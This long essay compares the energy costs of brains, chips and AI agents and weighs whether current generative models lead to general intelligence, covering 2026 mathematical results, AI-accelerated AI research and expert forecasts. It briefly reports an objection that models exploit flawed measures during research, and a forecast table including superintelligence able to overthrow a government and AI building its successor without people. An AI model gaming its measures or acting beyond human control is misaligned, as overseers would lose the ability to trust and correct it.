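| A programmer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1,200–5,900 Wh | 4½ days |

Suppose someone takes half an hour to write a page explaining how mortgages work. Their brain uses 10 Wh in that time, about 30 times as much as a chatbot uses for a short answer. Their laptop, at 50 watts, uses another 25 Wh. A reasoning model would use about half as much energy as the brain, although at the top of its range it would use three times as much.

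A coding agent can use more or less energy than a programmer's brain, depending on the job. If the agent uses 150 Wh on a job that would take a programmer two working days, it uses about half of the 320 Wh that the programmer's brain would. If the job would take the programmer an hour, the agent uses more than seven times as much energy as the brain. Correcting any mistakes the agent makes takes additional energy.

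Demanding tasks take only about 5% more brain energy than rest, according to a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025). Writing the page on mortgages therefore adds about 0.5 Wh to what the brain would have used anyway, slightly more than a chatbot uses for a short answer. Having a chatbot write the page saves almost no brain energy, because the person will use their brain for something else.

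### Why reasoning and agents use so much more

Reasoning models write many more tokens before they answer, and each token can take more energy. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured both effects on Nvidia's B200 chips. Averaged across models, solving problems with reasoning took 25 times as much energy per response as ordinary conversation. For Qwen 3 32B, which can run with or without reasoning, energy per token about doubled and energy per response rose 23-fold.

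Longer answers use more energy per token partly because a chip can handle fewer of them at once. To produce a token, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory. If it is answering 100 people, it can fetch each weight once and use it for all 100. Longer answers take up more memory themselves, so fewer answers can share each fetch. A chip serving a single agent also sits idle while the agent waits for a program to run. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent working through its steps one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded system answering many requests.

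Agents also use energy to reread earlier context. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his logs from the coding agent Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. Of those tokens, 96% were earlier context that the agent read again at each step, and only 0.4% were its output. He estimates the total energy use at 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt. Bahi's figure for a single agent task comes from this estimate.

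An average day of this work used 3.0 kWh, more than the 2.4 kWh that a whole human body uses in a day. But Hausfather is a heavy user. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimated 41 Wh for a median Claude Code session, while Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh. Couch and Hausfather both had to guess the energy per token, since Anthropic doesn't publish it, but most of the difference comes from how much work they gave the agent.

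All these figures go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Oviedo and colleagues expect better models, software and chips to cut energy use by another factor of 8 to 20. But they also calculate that total energy use can more than double if one query in ten needs long reasoning.

### Operations per joule

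Comparing the computing done by a brain and a chip requires an estimate of how much the brain does. If 100 trillion synapses each pass on one signal a second, and one arithmetic operation can stand in for each signal, the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Nobody knows whether one operation per signal is enough. In a 2020 review for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith reported that estimates based on the brain's parts mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and thought that 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match what a brain can do. Simulating the electrical behaviour of every cell would take far more, about 10²² operations a second according to a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

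An H100 chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second at 700 watts, or 2.8 trillion per joule. According to The Climate Brink, Nvidia's newer B300 chip is 3.8 times as efficient, which gives about 11 trillion per joule.

| Assumed brain operations per second | Operations per joule at 20 watts | Compared with a B300 chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.5 trillion | the chip is about 20 times as efficient |
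| 10¹⁵ | 50 trillion | the brain is about 5 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁷ | 5,000 trillion | the brain is nearly 500 times as efficient |

The chip's figures are for its maximum speed, which it seldom reaches in real work. Ostrovsky also points out that less than half of an AI datacenter's power goes to the chips. Together, these two facts could easily make a working datacenter five times less efficient than the table suggests. But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy efficient each year. At that rate, chips would become five times more efficient in about five years and 500 times more efficient in about 18, if the trend lasted that long.

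So it isn't clear that a brain does more computing per joule than the best chips. The middle estimate favours the brain, but by much less than comparing its 20 watts with a datacenter's power use would suggest.

### Why brains use so little power

Brain cells fire rarely, perhaps once a second or less on average, and a cell that isn't firing sends no signals. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that signalling takes about four times as much energy as the rest of the brain's activity, with synapses probably the largest users, so firing less saves a lot of energy. An ordinary layer in an artificial neural network multiplies every input by every weight, even where the result is close to zero. Many language models now save energy by using only some of their parameters for each token.

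A synapse also stores its strength where it uses it, while a conventional chip has to move numbers between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much. Datacenters reduce the energy used per user by sharing each fetch among many users. A brain has only one user, so it couldn't save energy this way, but it doesn't need to fetch synaptic strengths from a separate memory.

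Brains also save energy by running slowly. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip's circuits switch more than a billion times. Faster switching needs a higher voltage, and the energy needed to charge a circuit rises with the square of the voltage. Nerve signals are about a tenth of a volt and chips run at about 0.8 volts, a difference that alone would make the chip use 64 times as much energy for circuits of the same size. But slower hardware would make users wait longer for answers, and a developer who wants to train a model in three months can't accept the delay.

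### Spiking networks and brain-like chips

Neuromorphic chips copy some of these features. Many run spiking networks, whose units add up incoming signals and send a brief pulse only when the total passes a threshold. A unit that receives nothing new does no work, so these chips should save the most energy when there is little new input.

Spiking chips use less energy than conventional chips on suitable tasks. In 2019, Peter Blouw and colleagues compared several kinds of hardware recognising a spoken keyword with the same accuracy. Intel's spiking chip, Loihi, used about 100 times less energy per recognition than a graphics card, but only about five times less than a small chip built to run neural networks. The graphics card was also processing one recording at a time, which wastes most of its capacity.

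Larger tests have been less favourable to neuromorphic hardware. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, from 2018, compared the neuromorphic machine SpiNNaker with an ordinary computer cluster, using the same model of a small piece of cortex on both. SpiNNaker used 5.9 microjoules (millionths of a joule) each time a signal crossed a synapse, and the cluster used 5.8. If each synapse carries one signal per second, a real brain uses roughly 30 million times less energy per signal. SpiNNaker had needed far less energy per signal in earlier tests with simpler models, so its advantage depends heavily on what it is running.

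Keeping memory next to the circuits that do arithmetic may save more energy than using spikes does. IBM's NorthPole chip is designed this way and doesn't use spikes. In 2023 Dharmendra Modha and colleagues reported that it classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics card manufactured with comparable technology.

A 2026 chip copies the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, by ignoring routine signals and responding only to unexpected ones. According to Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control*, the chip detected irregular heartbeats with 98% accuracy in simulated tests, within a fifth of a heartbeat and twice as fast as conventional AI systems. It used 10,000 times fewer calculations, according to the headline. Detecting irregular heartbeats is an ideal task for such a chip because most heartbeats are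 alike. A language model can ignore much less because every token brings new information. Using fewer calculations also doesn't reduce energy use proportionally, because moving data can take more energy than calculating.

Software can also be made smaller. Michigan Public's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* describes a model of V4, a visual area whose cells respond to colours, textures and curves. Ben Cowley and colleagues trained a model with 60 million variables on data from macaque monkeys, then removed redundant parts and compressed the rest to 10,000 variables. The smaller model performed nearly as well. It should need much less energy to run because it is 6,000 times smaller, although it imitates only one part of the visual system.

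### Saving energy without saving data

Cowley's team needed the large model to make the small one, so their method doesn't show that a network can learn from less data. The same is true of most ways to save energy. Google reduced the energy Gemini uses per answer 33-fold, but that isn't evidence that the model learned from fewer examples.

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained SpikingBrain, a language model released in 2025, on about 150 billion tokens, roughly 2% of what comparable models need. But they started with the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, and converted them into a spiking design. SpikingBrain's low token count therefore doesn't show how much data such a design would need to learn from scratch. About 69% of the converted network's signals were zero, which could save energy on a suitable chip. The startup Flourish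 hopes to use a tiny fraction of today's computation, and it too could succeed without reducing the amount of data needed.

A method can save data but waste energy. The ensemble method q0, for example, went through the same text 960 times. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that most of the plausible ways to match human data efficiency will need more computation than today's leading models use.

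At 9 joules per token, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use about half a megawatt-hour to process 200 million words once. It could process them six times before using as much energy as a brain uses in 18 years. Byrnes expects a better algorithm to reach human-level intelligence on one gaming graphics card. A 450-watt card running for 18 years would use 71 MWh, which is 22 times what a brain uses in that time but less than a four-thousandth of the energy used to train Grok 4.

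## Whether current generative models lead to general intelligence

A model that uses data and energy inefficiently could still become generally intelligent if its developers can supply enough of both. Today's leading systems are generative models, which produce text and often images. Patel, Sutton, LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to found Safe Superintelligence, have doubted that this approach will lead to a general learner. Their reasons differ, and the events of 2026 weakened some of those reasons much more than others.

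### Adding skills one at a time

In June 2026, *The data black hole at the center of AI* made roughly this argument:

1. Models gain each skill mainly because developers add training data for it.
2. Developers can add data only for tasks they can foresee and find examples of.
3. Many jobs regularly involve problems unlike anything in that data.
4. So models trained this way will keep failing at parts of those jobs.

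Patel's evidence for the first premise includes the experts companies hire for each skill and how quickly rivals catch up. Epoch AI found that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can collect a leading model's answers and train on them, but it can't see the model's design or its developer's training tricks. If the design and tricks drove progress, Patel reasons, catching up would take longer. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since researchers can also spread them by changing jobs and publishing papers.

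*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* had already argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, companies are wasting money by training so many skills into them beforehand, and that if models won't, general intelligence isn't close.

Some of Patel's later evidence complicates the first premise. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes working with the Princeton student Jerry Han to study training sets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs. But the data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating more of it. Filtering can improve many skills at once, so this part of the progress doesn't look like adding skills one by one.

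The third premise is true of only some jobs. Patel considers software engineering a job with many unfamiliar problems, and would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026. If a model can do 19 of an office worker's 20 daily tasks, the firm still needs a person for the twentieth, and may also need someone to identify which task that is.

The best reply is that a new task can have familiar parts. No developer had examples of the unpublished ARC games, yet the best models learned them by playing, so the argument needs a narrower conclusion. It is strongest for skills that take months of practice and that a model can't learn from its context. Robotics is a good example. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations without producing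 a robot that can do complex, open-ended work.

### Imitation and experience

In a 2025 conversation with Patel, Sutton argued that language models are a poor starting point for a system that learns from experience. In his view, an intelligent agent has goals, acts, sees what happens and adjusts. A model in pretraining predicts what a person would write next, so it learns what people say about the world but not what its own actions would cause.

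Sutton has kept to this view. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, he credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence and says "all learning is continual". He and Javed also call training on synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think the world is far more complex than any simulator.

The premise about imitation is out of date for the leading models. During reinforcement learning, a coding model writes a program, runs it and tries again if it crashes, and training strengthens whatever worked. The model can find solutions that no person has written down. Sutton's argument is stronger for what happens after release, when the weights normally stay fixed. A model can save a note about a strange fault in a customer's database, but a year of working around such faults won't update its weights to make it better at finding them. The remedies, including Oak Lab's, have so far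 worked only in small systems.

A system with fixed weights might still be general. A company could collect what thousands of copies of a model encounter in a month and train the next version on it. The company would be learning continually even if each copy wasn't. This would work much better for common problems than for a fault that only one customer has.

### Text and the physical world

LeCun argues that a system that learns only by predicting text would never reach human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what people know about how objects behave, and an agent needs this knowledge to plan. Everyone knows, for example, that an object on a table moves when you push the table. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this, because nobody writes it down.

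OpenAI's models were answering that question correctly within about a year. Text evidently contains more physics than LeCun thought, since a model can infer a great deal from recipes, accident reports and novels. Most leading models also no longer learn from text alone. But describing what happens to a cup is easier than picking one up, and robots are still far behind chatbots. Image and video experiments give some support to LeCun's more specific claim, that models should predict abstract descriptions rather than words or pixels, but no system built this way yet rivals the leading models. He has since left Meta to found a company that builds world models.

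LeCun has also argued that small errors ruin long answers. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still right is

*(1 − e)ⁿ*

If a model has a one in a thousand chance of error on each token, its chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error is about 0.005%. The formula is correct, but its assumptions, including that a model can never recover from an error, don't describe current models. When Claude Fable 5.2 worked for 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it could test each step with a proof checker and rewrite the steps that failed. The argument still has some force where a model gets no feedback about its errors.

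### Generalising from what they learn

Sutskever complained in a November 2025 interview with Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said they did very well on difficult tests but made odd mistakes in ordinary use. For example, a user points out a bug, the model fixes it but introduces a second one, and when the user points out the second, the model brings back the first.

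In his explanation, Sutskever compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who practises for 100 and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models are like the first student, but more extreme, because companies choose training tasks with the tests in mind. His comparison is similar to that of Ana and Ben, except that he assumes the extra practice doesn't make the first student a better learner.

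Sutskever also responds to the argument that people learn from less data because evolution gave them a head start. Evolution could have prepared us to see and walk, but our distant ancestors did not write software or do algebra. If people learn even these recent skills quickly and reliably, they probably have a better general way of learning than machines do. This argument is strong against evolved priors about particular subjects but weaker against general ones, such as a habit of looking for causes or a preference for simple rules, which would help with algebra as much as with hunting.

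In late 2025 Sutskever could cite the models' poor scores on unfamiliar games. The best models have since mastered the ARC games, and they make the oddest mistakes of 2025 less often. But his suspicion of test scores applies to the ARC results too, since companies could have trained their models on similar games. He guessed that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

### Paying for training once

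Even if all four are right about how models learn, it may not matter to a company. The company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so a skill can be very expensive to teach and still make money. Patel asks readers to imagine a person who had to read every public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub to become a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because life is too short and the graduate could work on only one project at a time, whereas a model can read all of it and then work on millions of projects.

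The argument works for common tasks but is weaker for rare ones. Suppose adding a skill costs $20 million. If customers use it 200 million times, the cost is ten cents a use. If only 300 people need it, and each uses it 200 times a year, the cost in the first year is over $300 a use. A person who learns the skill in a few weeks would be cheaper. Much of the economy depends on small amounts of specialised knowledge, such as how one hospital schedules its operating theatres, so a company could automate a great deal of work and still leave many tasks that aren't worth training a model to do.

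Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, answered Patel's June essay by arguing that the interest in data efficiency leads the field in the wrong direction. He compares it to the bad career strategy of working on your weaknesses instead of making the most of your strengths. Lambert accepts that the brain proves efficient learning is possible, but he says that matching it might take $100 trillion of research and that nobody can predict when a scientific breakthrough will come. In his view, existing methods will clearly produce models that transform the economy.

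Patel agreed that companies should keep scaling what works, but replied that the differences between models and people still show what remains to be solved before general intelligence, and that models which are already so useful would be far more powerful if they also learned efficiently. The two were partly answering different questions. Lambert was mostly discussing where to put effort, and advice on that can be good whether or not the current path leads to a general learner.

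Lambert doesn't seem to think that rising benchmark scores show that current generative models lead to general intelligence. *State of play of AI progress*, an essay from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says that when researchers realise current methods can solve a new benchmark, they focus intensely on it, often by adding similar problems to the training data, and the scores rise sharply. The essay calls this a normal technological process and denies that it means intelligence is rising just as sharply.

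### Getting general learning from breadth

A more ambitious defence is that scaling will eventually fix the learning problem too. Pretraining on varied text produced in-context learning without anyone planning it. If that variety taught models to learn, more of it might teach them to learn almost anything. They would then need little data to learn something new, even though their pretraining had used a great deal.

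The calculation that even an infinitely large model would need far more text than a person doesn't rule this out. It estimates how much data a model needs to reach a given loss, but a small drop in loss might come with a large improvement in the ability to learn new tasks. The late appearance of induction heads in small models may be an example.

Lake and Baroni's results show the limits of the idea. Their network became fully systematic on tasks like those it had practised, but failed every item that required longer outputs. More variety would probably have fixed that failure, but the designers would have had to know what to vary. Models also lose what they learn in context when the context ends. If breadth alone were going to teach models to improve their own weights from a few examples, there would probably be some sign of it by now, but the twenty-fact experiment on the Qwen3 models found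 little. Those models were fairly small, so the evidence is modest.

### The mathematics of 2026

AI's progress in mathematics has been the biggest surprise for people who thought models could only rearrange their training data. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

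No training set contained these proofs, so models can go beyond their data in at least one important sense. Human proofs mostly combine known techniques, so the objection that these proofs do the same would apply to most human mathematics too.

The proofs tell us very little about learning from small amounts of data. The models had read most of the mathematics ever published and practised on huge numbers of problems. They also had a great advantage that most work doesn't offer, which is that checking a formal proof is cheap and reliable. If a model has a probability *p* of finding a proof on each independent attempt, its chance of finding one in *n* attempts is

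*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 5,000 independent attempts will produce at least one correct solution 99.3% of the time, and a checker can pick it out. If a model instead writes 5,000 plans for reviving a failing restaurant, one may be excellent, but identifying it would require running restaurants for a year. Without a checker, all 5,000 plans together may be little more useful than the first.

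Informal proofs take more work to check than formal ones. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical results on 6 October, many with formal versions. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Patel quotes a different reservation from the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that models are starting to automate proof but that there is "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Ord's point matters more to a mathematician who values understanding, though Patel's may be enough for a company that only wants its next model to score better.

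### Using models to find better learning methods

OpenAI and Anthropic are already using models to do AI research, and this leads to the strongest argument that data inefficiency won't stand in the way for long. Its steps are as follows:

1. Models do very well at research whose results a computer can measure.
2. Much AI research is of this kind, because a researcher can test an idea by training a model and checking its score.
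3. So models that learn inefficiently can still automate most AI research.
4. Automated researchers can then look for methods that learn from less data, which would help in every field.

One of Patel's readers called this circular, since it relies on systems that learn inefficiently to discover efficient learning. But an inefficient search can still find an efficient learner. Evolution is wasteful, and it produced the human brain. Google DeepMind's slow outer search likewise found a learning rule better than the ones people had designed.

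The second step is more doubtful. Cindy Wu objected on X that choosing the right measure is most of the difficulty, because a model will exploit any flaw in a bad one. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as loss on unseen text, how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Discoveries aimed at one measure also tend to help with other tasks. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works well on a wide range of other tasks.

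A further objection is that even clever people need practice to get good at most things, and AI companies lack the records that would let their models practise. For example, no archive describes how a particular factory's oldest machine sounds before it jams. Better data efficiency can't help with data that doesn't exist, and an automated AI researcher can't invent that data without knowing what counts as success. The technology analyst Herbie Bradley has made a similar argument, as did Patel, who wrote of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" in which models improve by working throughout the economy.

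The objection shows that progress could be slower outside laboratories, but it doesn't show that current methods can't lead to general intelligence. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could start a job badly and improve, as people do, though it would still have to wait for a machine to jam before it could learn from the jam. It might do better than a person, since copies in a thousand factories could share what they learned.

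### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best outside evidence on the third step comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team looked at internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up.

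The estimate is uncertain. The Rundown AI gives a central figure of 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica notes that different analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic's public models alone would not clearly show a lasting acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for its conclusion.

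To double the pace of AI progress, AI help would have to more than double the rate at which researchers improve algorithms. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that progress comes from better algorithms and more training computation, and that AI help speeds up only the first. Suppose algorithms used to supply 60% of the progress and computation 40%. To double the total, algorithms would have to improve 2.7 times as fast, because 0.6 × 2.7 + 0.4 is about 2.

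Finding better algorithms also takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2.7 times as fast takes about seven times as much labour. Cotra uses ranges and arrives at a factor of 4 to 9, then suggests roughly 10 to allow for new ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff estimated a factor of 12 when asked how much the company's internal models help them. These figures are rough and would change a lot under a different assumption about how much experiments matter. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

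For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to company figures reported by The Rundown AI. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

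People still supply most of the direction. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) notes that people set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning is a tiny share of what the agents write. By then, OpenAI had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. In interviews for the November figures, staff criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining.

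That last detail is the most relevant to whether models can find better ways to learn. The other results show faster progress on tasks with clear answers, which a company can achieve by saving computation or adding data. None of them shows a new model learning from fewer examples than the previous one.

### Forecasts

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Patel argues that AI research rewards the same mix of persistence and wide knowledge as mathematics does, and cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

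Patel stands by the earlier criticism of how models learn. Answering critics on 24 November, Patel described current models as worse than people at almost everything and said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". Patel previously expected these weaknesses to hold back progress, but now expects narrow progress in AI research to remove them.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects general intelligence to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil accepts that AI speeds up research but doubts that this speedup can sustain itself for long while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Each improvement in software would have to make the next one easier to find, and Erdil sees too little evidence that it would. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagrees and expects limitations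 such as data inefficiency to "melt away" once AI has automated AI research.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have made forecasts closer to Kokotajlo's. Clark gave his in the newsletter Import AI (2026), and *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Christiano's.

| Forecaster | Date | What they expect | Probability |
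|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without people, by the end of 2028 | 60% or more |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | over 50% |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | about 20% |

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

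These forecasters read the same reports and talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates would be. They are also forecasting different things. For example, a system could do all of AI research and still learn slowly in a hospital or a kitchen, at least until the next model incorporated its discoveries.

### Agreeing on the gap and disagreeing on the danger

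Steven Byrnes and the writer Yarrow Bouchard both believe that current algorithms lack something fundamental that brains have. Bouchard concludes that artificial general intelligence isn't close, because nobody knows how to supply the missing part, whereas Byrnes concludes that much better algorithms exist but haven't been found yet. If one could run on a single gaming graphics card, a small group might go from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence with little warning, and governments couldn't prevent it just by watching the largest datacenters.

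When another writer called these conclusions nearly opposite, Byrnes objected that they sounded very compatible. In a sense they are, since it can be true both that nobody knows the method today and that it will be cheap and dangerous once somebody does. The disagreement is about how much we can infer from present ignorance about the time remaining.

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks became a central part of training leading models in a single year, 2025. But researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989 and still have no solution that works in a leading model. A missing idea can therefore turn up next month or take decades, so Bouchard's premise supports a wide range of dates better than it supports a late date.

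Automated research makes a long delay less likely if machines can search for the missing idea. Data efficiency looks like a reasonable candidate for such a search because the BabyLM and Slowrun contests already score it, and Qiushi Engine's BabyLM entry shows that an AI research system can compete with people at improving it.
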